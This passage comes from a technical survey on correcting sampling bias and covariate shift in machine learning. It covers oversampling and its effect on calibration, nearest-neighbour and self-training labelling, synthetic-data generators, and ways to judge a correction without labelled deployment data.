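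Hassanat and colleagues measured the distortion by adding the best possible constant correction to the log odds of each logistic regression trained on oversampled data. On five real datasets, 86% of the models were still less well calibrated than the uncorrected baseline. The remaining calibration error was typically four to five times as large as with class weights.

The identity relies on a flexible model and enough data to learn the altered probabilities exactly. In small samples, smoothing can also reduce chance variation, which the identity does not account for. That reduction is probably why KDE could beat a lower threshold in Ahmad and colleagues' simulations.

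Xia and Klusowski also argue theoretically that it is better to rebalance the data than to correct the model's output, because correcting the predicted odds magnifies errors in small probabilities. For a standard model with a fixed number of parameters, their bound on the error is of order 1/√(π₁N₁) for a corrected output and 1/√N₁ for rebalanced data. The first is about three times as large when the rare class makes up 10% of the population. Random oversampling also achieves the better rate, so this result is not a reason to prefer synthetic values.

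Under covariate shift, oversampling should increase both classes in a bucket by the same factor, so that p(y|x) stays unchanged. But KDE and SMOTE also distort the distribution of each class, and these distortions cancel only if they are the same in both classes. Both methods can therefore make predicted probabilities less accurate even when the counts are exactly right.

### F1, ranking and calibration

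To test the practical effect of oversampling, Hassanat and colleagues split each dataset and oversampled only the training part. They used logistic regression and two boosted-tree models, XGBoost and LightGBM. They checked whether each oversampling method beat the best of three simple alternatives: leaving the data alone, weighting the classes, and choosing a better classification threshold.

With logistic regression, the best oversampling method on each dataset beat the best alternative by 0.004 to 0.107 in F1. Each was picked from up to 91 methods, so some would come out ahead by luck. In a separate analysis of 17 combinations of dataset and classifier, the best method never had a statistically significant advantage, and on the accident data with boosted trees, even the best methods did significantly worse than using a better threshold.

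The evidence is strongest on the large datasets. For fraud with XGBoost, the 95% confidence interval for the best method's advantage was −0.004 to 0.000, which rules out a useful gain. For lung surgery with logistic regression, it was −0.045 to +0.194, so a substantial benefit is possible. Hassanat and colleagues do not report whether additional real cases would have passed the same test.

Across all the experiments, oversampling raised F1 at the default threshold by a median of 0.06. AUC, which measures ranking, changed by a median of −0.0002. Like lowering the threshold, oversampling made the models predict the rare class more often without making them better at telling the classes apart.

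Predicting the rare class more often can be a mistake. In the fraud data, logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.88 without resampling and 0.42 with SMOTE. There were about 100 legitimate payments for each fraudulent one, so balancing the classes multiplied the odds of fraud by about 100. A payment with a 1% chance of being fraudulent was therefore given a probability of about 50%.

Calibration usually worsened, but how often depended on the classifier. Hassanat and colleagues say in their summary that it worsened in 77–93% of cases, but their detailed results show a wider range, from about 93% with logistic regression to 70% with XGBoost and 58% with LightGBM. On the accident data, most methods did not worsen the calibration of boosted trees.

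*Tipping the Balance* (2026) re-evaluated published clinical prediction tasks and found that rebalancing often worsened calibration. It advises against routine rebalancing when doctors need accurate risk estimates. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) recommends recalibrating tree ensembles after resampling whenever predicted probabilities guide decisions.

Much of the more favourable literature on SMOTE has weaker controls. Intharah and colleagues counted comparisons between SMOTE and newer variants in papers by the variants' inventors, and found that the new method won 79% of those with a winner. They also estimate that 37% of applications oversample the whole dataset before splitting it. Synthetic training points can then lie next to the test cases they came from, which makes the model look better than it is.

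The finding that a threshold can replace oversampling does not apply to covariate shift, where the equivalent alternatives are importance weighting and resampling real examples. The lesson about measurement still holds, so a higher F1 score after synthetic oversampling is not evidence that the shift has been corrected unless ranking or test error also improves.

### Learners that accept no weights

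Oversampling has the practical advantage of working with any learner. Ahmad and colleagues point out that it needs no change to standard software or ordinary cross-validation, whereas weighting requires a learner that accepts weights. Random oversampling has the same advantage, so synthetic values need a further justification.

TabPFN, a useful test case, is a neural network pretrained on a very large number of artificial tables. For a new task, it takes a set of labelled examples, called the context, and predicts the remaining labels without further training. The modeller therefore has no training loss to weight and can change only the context or the final predictions.

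The choice of context matters most when one class is very rare. *V4FinBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting corporate bankruptcy, notes that a random context of 10,000 companies contains only tens of positive examples. *Data Presentation Over Architecture* (2026), on credit risk, accordingly treats resampling as a way to construct the context.

*Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar, 2026) compared the options on 11 datasets using TabPFN-2.5. The share of the rare class ranged from 5% to 30%, and the context from 100 to 1,000 examples. The table shows the average accuracy over the two classes and the accuracy in whichever class did worse.

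| Correction | Average of the two classes | Worse class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 44.6% |
| Lower threshold | 79.3% | 72.9% |
| Removing common cases | 77.9% | 73.7% |
| Random oversampling | 62.1% | 25.9% |
| Synthetic rare cases | 69.1% | 40.7% |

Oversampling did worse than no correction, whether it used copies or synthetic examples. McDowell and colleagues suggest that repeated examples lead the model to fit sharp peaks around them. Synthetic examples did less harm than copies, but they came from TabPFGen, a generator based on the same kind of model, so the result is weak evidence about SMOTE or KDE.

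Removing cases could help under covariate shift, though lowering the threshold would not. If a region supplies 90% of the training examples and 50% of deployment cases, the modeller can discard examples from it until the proportions match. This loses information about the well-covered region and, like adding synthetic points, requires an estimate of the deployment mix, but all the remaining examples are real and have observed labels.

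## Adding information the training sample lacks

KDE, SMOTE and random oversampling take both their inputs and their labels from the biased sample. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) classes SMOTE as data augmentation, which enlarges or rebalances a dataset using what it already contains. The paper treats generating data for a different population as a separate task, domain transfer, which typically needs some information about that population. This information may be as easy to get as a list of unlabelled inputs or as hard to get as the results of a new laboratory experiment.

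### Unlabelled deployment inputs

A modeller who has deployment inputs but not their labels can borrow labels from the training data. Portier, Truquet and Yamane (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Sampling for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give each deployment input the label of its nearest training example, then train the model on these pairs. Because the inputs come from deployment, they have the right distribution, and only the labels can be wrong.

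The method is close to importance weighting. The earlier sample has 900 examples from region A and 100 from region B. If the modeller also has 1,000 deployment inputs, 500 from each region, the method copies each B example's label to five deployment inputs on average, and each A example's label to 0.56. These averages are the exact importance weights, and the modeller gets them without estimating a density or choosing a bandwidth.

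Portier and colleagues also considered picking a label at random from the k nearest neighbours. When the modeller uses the borrowed labels to estimate an average over deployment, such as a model's test error, the estimate is off by an amount of order

1/√m + 1/√n + (k/n)^(1/d),

where n is the number of training examples, m the number of deployment inputs and d the number of features. The last term reflects the distance to the neighbours and is smallest when k = 1. A single borrowed label is noisy, but the noise averages out over many deployment inputs, so a larger k only brings in labels from farther away. As in the bound for SMOTE, this term shrinks slowly when there are many features.

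The table compares the method with six ways of estimating importance weights. Portier and colleagues created the shift by subsampling the test data and averaged the results over 50 repeats.

| Dataset | Measure | Nearest-neighbour labels | Best of six weighting methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Squared error | 3,470 | 3,221 |
| Californian house prices | Squared error | 0.146 | 2.90 |
| Breast cancer | Accuracy | 96.3% | 96.5% |
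| Twonorm (simulated) | Accuracy | 93.3% | 95.8% |

Borrowed labels did far better than weighting on house prices, but the weighting results varied so much between repeats that a few runs with extreme weights may explain the gap. On the other datasets, the best weights did as well as borrowed labels or better. The comparison has no uncorrected model, so it does not show whether either correction was better than none.

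Self-training fits a model to the labelled data, uses it to predict labels for the unlabelled deployment inputs, adds the most confident predictions to the training set, and repeats. Those predictions tend to be for inputs that resemble the existing training data, so ordinary self-training can reinforce a sampling bias.

In *DCAST*, Tepeli and Gonçalves (2024) try to prevent this by making the additions more varied. Their method collects a large set of confident predictions for each class, clusters them, and adds only the most confident case from each cluster. They tested it on 11 classification datasets, with 30 random splits of each. For each split, they kept 20% of the data for testing and divided the rest into a labelled part (30%) and an unlabelled part (70%). They then biased the labelled part by drawing 90% of each class's examples from a single cluster.

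A small neural network trained with DCAST at a moderate diversity setting did significantly better on all 11 datasets than one trained on the biased labels alone. Ordinary self-training did significantly worse than that baseline on 10 datasets, and weights from kernel mean matching significantly lowered the network's accuracy on eight. DCAST made little difference to random forests and logistic regression on most datasets. Tepeli and Gonçalves suspect that regularisation kept those models from adapting to the new data.

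The comparison between DCAST and the weighting methods was not quite even. DCAST had an unbiased pool of unlabelled inputs amounting to 56% of each dataset, while the weighting methods had only the test inputs, 20%. The researchers also biased each class separately, so selection depended on y as well as x. That can change p(y|x), which importance weights based on x cannot correct. Because 10% of each class's examples still came from outside the favoured cluster, most of the underrepresented regions still contained some data.

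### Matching the target's covariance

*High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues, 2025) examines which mismatches between a generator and the target distribution matter when a modeller has a small sample from the target. In its theory, the label is a linear function of the features plus noise, with the same coefficients for real and synthetic data. The generator may get the features' mean wrong, or their covariance, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together.

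They prove that when the numbers of features and examples are both large, the covariance mismatch affects test error but the mean mismatch does not. With more examples than features, least squares has no bias here, and its expected squared error beyond the label noise is

(σ²/n) · Tr[Σ̂⁻¹(Σₜ + μₜμₜᵀ)].

Here σ² is the noise variance, n is the total number of real and synthetic examples, and μₜ and Σₜ are the target's mean and covariance. Σ̂ is XᵀX/n, where X is the matrix of all inputs, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

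The target mean μₜ is only one direction among p features, and all nₜ real examples share it, so together they determine the prediction at μₜ with an error of order σ²/nₜ. The covariance term adds up the errors in all p directions. With 600 features, 1,200 real examples and 1,200 synthetic ones, the total error is about σ²/3 if the covariances match. Moving the centre of the synthetic data can change only the part due to the mean, which is roughly σ²/1,200.

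The result depends on having real data from the target. If the modeller trains on synthetic data alone, nothing constrains the prediction at the target mean. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and the real and synthetic mean vectors are perpendicular, each of length 2√p. The formula of Rezaei and colleagues then gives an error five times as large as it would be with equal means.

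The theorem assumes that the sample comes from the target, so it does not show that a shift in the mean is harmless under sampling bias. It also assumes that the model has the right form. When a straight line is fitted to y = x², moving the inputs from [0, 1] to [1, 2] leaves their variance unchanged but raises the best slope from 1 to 3.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed total variance relative to the target, the best synthetic covariance is proportional to the target's. They use this result to choose images from a large generated pool. Starting from an empty set, their procedure repeatedly adds the image that brings the set's covariance closest to that of the real images, measured on features from a pretrained network. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 200 real images per class and 800 added ones.

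| Images added | Network trained from scratch | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 63.4% |
| Synthetic, chosen at random | 49.4% | 67.7% |
| Synthetic, closest to the real average | 50.0% | 67.0% |
| Synthetic, matched on covariance | 54.0% | 69.2% |
| Real | 61.1% | 74.4% |

For the network trained from scratch, covariance matching closed 58% of the gap between adding nothing and adding real images, compared with 30% for random selection. Selecting the images closest to the average did little better than random selection, probably because such images are too similar to each other. The best competing method, which keeps clusters of generated images that lie near real ones, reached 52.8% and 68.2%. With images from text-to-image models, the two methods performed about equally well.

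Under sampling bias, the target covariance would have to come from deployment inputs or published statistics, because matching the biased sample's own covariance would reproduce the bias.

### An imperfect generator for the target

The bound by Shidani and colleagues on mixing real and synthetic data implies that, for synthetic data to help, the generator's output should be closer to the target than the real training data are. In the y = x² example, KDE barely meets this condition, since its output is 0.56 from the target and the training data are 0.58 away. A generator that spread its inputs over [0.3, 2.3] would be 0.3 away from the deployment inputs on [0, 2], even though it would miss inputs below 0.3 and produce some above 2.

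For kernel regression, Shidani and colleagues give a second bound that also suggests how much synthetic data to use. Let r be the ratio of synthetic to real examples. With plenty of real data, the main terms are

D_train/r² + r² · D_gen,

where D_train and D_gen measure how far the training data's true function and the generator's function are from the target's. The sum is smallest at r = (D_train/D_gen)^(1/4). If the two distances are equal, the best ratio is 1, and even a generator 16 times closer to the target raises it only to 2. This is in line with the researchers' practical advice to use between one and two synthetic examples per real one.

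However, the second bound applies to changes in the relation between input and label. Under covariate shift that relation is the same everywhere, so D_train is zero and the formula provides no basis for adding synthetic data. A related formula, for data without shift, depends on how the data are scaled. For the brain scans, it gave a best ratio of 1.96 with raw pixel values, close to the observed 2, but 0.12 after normalisation. A modeller would still need validation data from the target to choose the ratio.

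In the brain-scan test, the generator had learned from most of the target contractor's scans in a collection of over 200,000. The downstream model, which marks multiple sclerosis lesions, had a training set of only 100 scans. Where both real and synthetic scans were available, adding real ones worked better. In a version of the test without a shift, adding more real scans kept lowering the loss, while adding synthetic scans lowered it at first and then raised it.

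Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, to add examples of under-represented medical conditions and patient groups. They point out that expert labelling can be too expensive, or practically impossible when a condition is rare. A diffusion model can add information about these patients if it has learned from images the classifier never saw. If it has learned only from the classifier's own biased training set, it has the same limit as KDE.

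A later study, *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, used AUC to compare how well models ranked patients in different groups. AUC differed between racial groups by 0.014 for one model trained on synthetic X-rays and by 0.030 to 0.075 for models trained on real datasets. Between age groups, the synthetic-data model's difference was 0.017, within the real-data models' range of 0.011 to 0.036. As with the generalisation gap, a smaller difference is an improvement only if AUC rises for the group where it was lower.

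A small difference at one hospital also does not guarantee a small one elsewhere. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* examined models that use signs of a patient's demographic group as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Removing the shortcuts made the models fairer on data like their training data, but this fairness did not carry over to shifted data.

### Patterns that stay the same across environments

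Some methods use no deployment data but assume that certain patterns will hold there. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, look for patterns that hold across several "environments" within the training data, such as different operating conditions of an engine. Their method, IGDPR, has four steps:

1. Sort the training data into environments, using known conditions or clustering.
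2. Train an encoder that compresses each row of data, with a penalty if predictions from the compressed rows are more accurate in some environments than in others.
3. Train a diffusion model on the compressed rows, and steer it towards points where the encoder's predictor agrees with the intended label and away from crowded regions.
4. Cluster the real and synthetic rows, and give more weight to clusters that are sparse and easy to predict.

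Cao and colleagues tested IGDPR on four industrial datasets, averaging over five random seeds. They compared it with training on the original data and with three other generators, each under four weighting schemes. The table's middle results column shows TabDDPM, a standard diffusion model for tabular data, combined with IGDPR's own cluster weights, so the difference between the last two columns comes mainly from the guided generator.

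| Dataset | Measure | Original data | TabDDPM with cluster weights | IGDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas sensors | Accuracy | 64.8% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| Scania trucks | Accuracy | 90.8% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| MetroPT-3 (trains) | Mean squared error | 0.261 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| C-MAPSS (simulated jet engines) | Root mean squared error | 45.5 | 45.3 | 45.2 |

The guided generator's advantage is clear only for the gas sensors, where it is several times the standard deviation across seeds. For the trucks and trains, it is little more than one standard deviation. For the jet engines, even the total improvement over the original data is less than one standard deviation.

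The engine results are also inconsistent. Cao and colleagues report that R², the share of variance the model explains, rose from 0.82 to 0.87. But they also report that squared error fell by only 1.2%, which would leave R² at about 0.82 on the same test data. In their test of the invariance penalty, the errors for the same dataset are about 108 rather than 45.

The gas-sensor result may reflect a change in p(y|x) rather than covariate shift. The model was trained on the first five batches of a 36-month series and tested on the last five, while the sensors aged. If an ageing sensor responds differently to the same gas, then p(y|x) has changed. The experiments also did not compare the generator with KDE, SMOTE or random oversampling, so they do not show whether it is better than a simpler method.

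Invariance across known environments cannot determine what happens outside all of them. For example, if the modeller splits the training inputs on [0, 1] into two environments at 0.5, both x² and the earlier alternative that stays flat beyond 1 predict perfectly in each environment.

### New real labels

Cancels, a method for chemical data from the team that developed Imitate and Mimic, assumes a shape for the population's distribution but uses it only to decide which experiments to run. *Combatting over-specialization bias in growing chemical databases* traces the bias to researchers' tendency to test compounds similar to those that worked before. Models trained on the results make reliable predictions only for similar compounds, which encourages researchers to test more of them. In two datasets on how chemicals break down in the environment, the compounds added between 2000 and 2015 did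 not close the gap between the main group and a smaller, structurally different one.

Cancels compresses each compound's list of yes/no structural features into five numerical axes. It then fits Imitate's bell curve on each axis, discouraging fits that extend beyond the range of known compounds. It searches a pool such as PubChem, a large public database, for real compounds that fall where the curve is higher than the data. Candidates in the emptiest regions are most likely to be selected, and the process stops when more compounds would no longer improve the fit. Chemists then test the selected compounds.

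A high share of the compounds suggested for the soil dataset were fungicides and herbicides, although Cancels received no information about their uses. Cancels selects compounds partly at random because testing only the highest-scoring ones could create a new bias.

To measure the effect on predictions, the team used Tox21, a set of 11,093 compounds with several labels each. They divided it into a training set, a pool and a test set, and compared four ways of training a classifier:

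- on the training set alone
- on the training set plus the whole pool
- on the training set plus the compounds Cancels selected
- on the training set plus compounds chosen to make the bias worse

*Combatting over-specialization bias in growing chemical databases* found that, over repeated splits, Cancels's selection gave significantly higher accuracy than each of the other three. The improvement over the whole pool is surprising because the pool contained every selected compound and many more, all with real labels. This suggests that the mix of compounds mattered as well as their number. But the comparison lacks a random selection of the same size, which would be much harder to beat than a selection that worsens the bias and would show how much the choice of compounds contributed.

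Active learning also chooses which cases to label, usually those on which the current model is least certain. This can greatly reduce the labeling needed. In one chemistry project the team cites, a model trained this way on 10% of the available labels outperformed one trained on randomly selected data. However, the chosen cases suit the model used to select them and may be less useful for another. Cancels uses only the inputs, so its choices do not depend on a model or a prediction task.

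A wrong assumption does less damage in Cancels than in Imitate. If the population ends where the data end, Imitate adds false cases to the training set, but Cancels finds few or no candidates beyond that point. If Cancels does select compounds of no practical interest, the chemists waste some experiments but still get true labels.

### Reaching an empty region, and the cost

The table shows several of these additions applied to the y = x² example, where training inputs cover [0, 1] and deployment inputs cover [0, 2]. In every row after the first, the straight line is fitted only to the added data, in unlimited quantity.

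| What the modeller adds | Labels beyond x = 1 | Line's mean squared error in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.67 |
| Deployment inputs with nearest-neighbour labels | 1 everywhere | 1.16 |
| Deployment inputs labelled by self-training | x − 1/6 | 0.67 |
| Training examples stretched to cover [0, 2] | x²/4 | 1.84 |
| Generated inputs on [0.3, 2.3] with correct labels | x² | 0.22 |
| Deployment inputs with observed labels | x² | 0.089 |

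Nearest-neighbour labelling makes the line worse than no correction, because every input beyond 1 gets its label from the edge of the training data. The theory of Portier and colleagues does not cover this case because it assumes training data throughout the target region. The method works much better where training data is sparse. If one training example in twenty lies between 1 and 2, a training set of 1,000 has about 50 there, roughly 0.02 apart, so the copied labels are nearly correct.

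Self-training doesn't change the line, because the new points lie exactly on it. A quadratic would label them correctly, but it doesn't need correcting.

The fourth row is a simple case of optimal transport, which Abdel-Azim and colleagues list among the methods for domain transfer. It moves the training inputs until their distribution matches that of the deployment inputs, and in its basic form each example keeps its label. An example that moves from x = 1 to x = 2 keeps its label of 1, although the correct label at x = 2 is 4. Keeping the label would be right if a new instrument had doubled every reading, but under covariate shift it produces wrong labels.

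The generator in the fifth row produces correctly labeled points in the empty region only because the example assumes the correct labels are available. In practice, they would have to come from data beyond 1 or from a reliable theory, such as a physical simulation.

Most of these methods take little computing time. Nearest-neighbour labelling took less than a hundredth of a second on each benchmark dataset, while KLIEP took between 8 and 30 seconds, including tuning. DCAST retrains the model up to 100 times. Once trained, IGDPR needs about 45 seconds on one graphics processor to generate 10,000 rows, but the modeller must also be able to identify meaningful environments. For a target-domain generator, the main effort is collecting enough target data to train it.

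Real labels usually cost the most per example, and they can take a long time to collect, as in tests of how a pesticide breaks down in soil. But a modeller may not need many. In the y = x² example, a line fitted to 20 randomly chosen, labelled deployment cases has an expected error of about 0.10, compared with 0.67 for a line fitted to unlimited data from [0, 1]. The lender that rejects everyone below a credit-score cut-off could get such labels by approving a small random share of those applicants, though some of the loans would go unpaid.

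## Judging the benefit without labelled test data

A modeller who adds synthetic examples has to judge whether the new model will do better in deployment than the old one. They can check this directly by testing both models on a random sample of labelled deployment cases. With 400 cases, for example, they can estimate an error rate of 25% to within about four percentage points. Without such a sample, modellers usually rely on cross-validation, which splits the training data into parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others. If the training data come from biased sampling, every part has the same bias.

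### How cross-validation picks the wrong correction

Take the earlier sample with 900 examples from region A and 100 from region B, where deployment cases split evenly between the two.

| Model | Error in A | Error in B | Cross-validation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 10% | 40% | 13.0% | 25% |
| Useful correction | 14% | 20% | 14.6% | 17% |
| Useless correction | 9% | 41% | 12.2% | 25% |

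Cross-validation ranks the useless correction first and the useful one last because 90% of the held-out cases come from A. More data from the same sources would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. If the held-out data also contain synthetic points, the result partly measures how well the model predicts the generator's output.

Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, found both mistakes using real loan data. An online lender had granted 1,967 loans without its usual screening, providing an unbiased test sample. In that sample, 66% of borrowers defaulted, compared with 39% of the 39,579 who had passed the screening. The table compares several ways of adding rejected applicants, with guessed labels, to the training data.

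| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC in cross-validation on screened loans | AUC on unscreened loans |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.730 | 0.801 |
| Label them all as defaulters | 0.733 | 0.680 |
| Random labels, at an assumed default rate for each score band | 0.728 | 0.804 |
| Self-training with a simple labelling model | 0.736 | 0.807 |

Labelling everyone as a defaulter improved results in cross-validation but made them much worse on unscreened loans. Random labels did worse than no correction in cross-validation but slightly better on unscreened loans. Self-training came first on both measures, so cross-validation can pick the right method. Among 28 variants of self-training, however, the cross-validation ranking had a correlation of −0.0009 with the ranking on unscreened loans.

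For the uncorrected model, cross-validation gave too low an AUC but too good a Brier score (0.18, against 0.21 on unscreened loans). The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

As a substitute, Kozodoi and colleagues propose a measure called kickout. The original model selects from past borrowers, then the corrected model selects from past borrowers and rejected applicants together. Kickout is the fraction of the originally selected defaulters that the corrected model drops, minus the fraction of the originally selected repayers it drops. For example, dropping half of the defaulters and a tenth of the repayers gives 0.4.

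The measure uses only observed labels, but it requires the rejected applicants' details and the assumption that they default more often than past borrowers. Its correlation with AUC on the unscreened loans was 0.41. With only 28 variants, the 95% interval is roughly 0.04 to 0.68, even if the variants are treated as independent.

### Holding out a source or a region

If the training data came from several sources, the modeller can leave one out, repeat the whole correction on the others, and test on the items found only in the omitted source. This also checks the duplicate counts. In the earlier example of 100 records with 40 singletons, the Good–Toulmin estimator predicts that another 20 records will add about 7.6 new items. If a held-out source of 20 records adds 15, the counts are probably too low, or that source covers a different part of the population. But the test cannot assess groups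 that every source misses.

An external dataset is a stronger check if its collectors worked independently. Chauhan and colleagues cite a radiology review that recommends using one to detect selection bias. They also cite a review of 152 medical prediction studies, 63 of which had an unrepresentative study population or gave too little information to tell.

Holding out a region tests extrapolation, but only inside the range of the data. In the y = x² example, the modeller could train on [0, 0.5] and test on [0.5, 1]. A straight line then has a squared error of 0.084 and a quadratic has none, so the modeller would choose the quadratic. That choice is right if the true curve still follows x² beyond x = 1. If the curve instead stays flat at 1 from there onwards, the quadratic refitted on [0, 1] has a deployment error of 1.27, compared with 0.10 for the refitted line.

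### Adding a known bias to better data

Another approach starts from a dataset that represents its population well. The modeller sets aside a test set, deliberately biases the rest, applies the correction and measures the error on the test set. This gives a true test error, but for an artificial bias.

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the type of sampling bias. Tepeli and Gonçalves compared several ways of biasing a sample on 11 datasets. Favouring cases near the average kept 63% of the data and hardly reduced accuracy on most datasets. Drawing most of each class from one cluster kept 17% on average and reduced accuracy the most on ten of the 11. Part of that loss comes from having fewer examples, so they also drew random subsamples.

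A test of the duplicate-based method must simulate both the bias and the sources, including any dependence between the sources. The simulation is best based on what the modeller knows about how the real sources work. Even then, success shows only that the correction can handle the simulated bias, which the real data may not have.

### Weighting the held-out cases

Importance-weighted cross-validation keeps the usual splits but multiplies each held-out loss by the importance weight. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) gives the formula for K parts:

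estimated test error = (1/K) Σₖ (1/|Tₖ|) Σ w(xᵢ) · L(yᵢ, fₖ(xᵢ)).

The inner sum runs over the examples in part Tₖ, and fₖ is the model trained without that part. In the first table, weighting A by 0.56 and B by 5 changes the three cross-validation results to 25%, 17% and 25%, which are the deployment errors. With 100 examples from B, the first estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect an improvement of eight points.

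The estimate quickly becomes less reliable in regions with fewer examples. Suppose B has only 10 of 1,000 examples, each with a weight of 50, and a model gets 5% of B cases wrong. These mistakes should add 2.5 percentage points to the test error. But in 60% of samples the model gets all ten examples right, so they add nothing to the estimate, and in the other 40% they add at least five points.

*Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) examines how this skew affects the choice of model. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) reduces the variation in the estimate with a control variate, a quantity whose average is known, so that its deviation from that average in the sample can help correct the estimate. This method led to better choices of model settings, but it cannot supply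 the missing cases.

A modeller without deployment inputs could take the weights from the duplicate counts, but this would be circular because the same counts were used to choose where to add points. If the counts put half of deployment in B when the true share is 10%, the weighted cross-validation error still falls from 25% to 17%, while the actual test error rises from 13% to 14.6%.

Weights also correct only the selection they are designed for. Ulichney and Coston studied hospital data with both covariate shift and selective labels (outcomes were available for only some cases). Correcting the covariate shift alone estimated the error about as well as correcting both at one hospital, but much worse at another.

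*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used the unscreened loans to check several methods of estimating a model's performance. The table shows each method's typical error.

| Method | AUC | Brier score | Default rate among approved loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened loans only | 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| Screened loans, weighted | 0.128 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Weights combined with predicted losses | – | 0.051 | 0.117 |
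| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

Weighting hardly helped, probably because it cannot represent kinds of applicant that the lender never approved. Bayesian evaluation adds the rejected applicants to the test data. It randomly labels each one using the probability of default from an earlier scoring model, calculates the performance measure, and averages the result over many rounds of labelling.

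The earlier scores supply an assumption about p(y|x) that the screened loans cannot provide. The method therefore depends on how good those scores are, although in simulations even badly corrupted scores gave better estimates than ignoring the rejected applicants. It also needs the right proportion of rejected applicants. The lender historically approved 20–40% of applications, but approved applications make up 69% of the screened applications in the data. Even if every rejected applicant in the data had defaulted, the overall default rate would be 58%, below the 66% in the unscreened sample.

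In the 2024 paper's estimates, better evaluation raised the expected return more than better training data did. Using Bayesian evaluation to choose the approval rate raised it by up to 5.67 percentage points, compared with up to 2.07 for the paper's training method.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled inputs

Whether augmentation makes the training inputs more like the unlabelled deployment inputs is a poor guide to accuracy. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, labelling all rejected applicants removed almost all of the mismatch in inputs, yet the resulting models often did no better than the uncorrected one. Labelling a few carefully chosen applicants reduced the mismatch by only 4% but recovered 22–36% of the performance lost to the bias.

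Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use the model's confidence instead. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), has two steps:

1. On held-out training data, find the confidence level below which the share of inputs equals the model's error rate.
2. Predict that the deployment error rate equals the share of deployment inputs below that level.

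The uncorrected model in the first table has an error rate of 13% on held-out data. If 10% of A inputs and 40% of B inputs fall below the threshold, ATC correctly predicts a deployment error of 25%. ATC's estimates on image and text benchmarks were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

Augmentation can undermine this check because it changes the model's confidence. Suppose the model still gets 40% of B inputs wrong, but mislabelled synthetic points have made it so confident there that only 10% of B inputs fall below the threshold. To match the 13% error rate, about 13% of A inputs must fall below it too. ATC then predicts a deployment error of 12%, less than half the true figure.

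The choice of confidence score also matters. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports a cardiac classification test with synthetic shifts, restricted to the two rarest classes. ATC's average error was 3.2 percentage points when it used the highest class probability and 18.8 when it used the energy score.

Other methods move labels from the training data to the deployment inputs. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) does this with optimal transport and shows that the estimate is accurate if the shift approximately preserves labels. In the y = x² example, transport stretches the inputs from [0, 1] to [0, 2] but keeps their labels. The estimated error is 0.34 for the line x − 1/6 (true error 0.67) and 1.76 for the best deployment line (true error 0.089), so a modeller who trusted these estimates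 would reject the best line.

### An upper bound from partial statistics

Liu and colleagues designed a method for modellers who have no deployment records but can get population statistics. It requires joint data on some of the variables that drive selection, such as age and insurance, plus the mean and variance of every other variable. The bound is

test error ≤ average training loss, weighted by w · φ.

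Here w is the importance weight for the known selection variables, and the factor φ accounts for other selection variables, such as disability. For each combination of predictors and outcome, φ is the combination's highest frequency in any group defined by those other variables, divided by its average frequency in the training data.

Suppose patients with a disability make up a tenth of the training data, and a model gets 40% of predictions wrong for them and 10% wrong for other patients. The training error is 13%. If there are only two kinds of case, one that the model always gets right and one that it always gets wrong, φ is 0.40/0.13 for the second kind and the bound is 40%. If 30% of deployment patients have a disability, the actual error is 19%.

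To find the remaining selection variables, the method searches for selection probabilities that make the weighted training data match the population's means and variances. Liu and colleagues tested it on 255,612 participants in All of Us, a US health research programme, after simulating selection by factors such as income and insurance. They chose tasks with a large gap between training and target performance, and measured log loss, which penalises a model for giving the true outcome a low probability. The bound held in 97% of cases, compared with 82% for the best alternative. It was 0.06 above the true loss on average, and no more than 0.17 above in 95% of cases.

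They also trained models on records from one US hospital and used All of Us as the target. The bound was close to the actual loss for hypertension and type 2 diabetes, but there was no true value to compare it with for deaths in hospital.

The bound is more useful for deciding whether to deploy a model than for choosing between two models. A correction can lower the upper bound while raising the actual error, especially when the gap between the two varies by about as much as the improvement. Small samples and strong selection can also make the bound too low. The bound assumes that every kind of case in the population can appear in the training data, so it does not cover regions with no training data.

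### A comparison that isolates each part

None of these checks explains why a correction worked. For that, the modeller needs several versions of the training data, all based on the same estimate m_b of the number of examples missing from each bucket b. If the bucket holds c_b real examples, the versions are:

- the original data
- the original data plus m_b repeated real examples per bucket
- the original data with a weight of (c_b + m_b)/c_b on each example
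- the original data plus m_b KDE points per bucket
- the original data plus m_b SMOTE points per bucket
- the original data plus the same total number of KDE or SMOTE points, made from examples drawn at random from the whole dataset

The randomly placed points should use the same bandwidths and neighbours as the others, so that only their distribution across buckets differs.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
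|---|---|
| Repeated examples and original data | Changing the mix of cases |
| Weights and repeated examples | How the learner responds to weights rather than copies |
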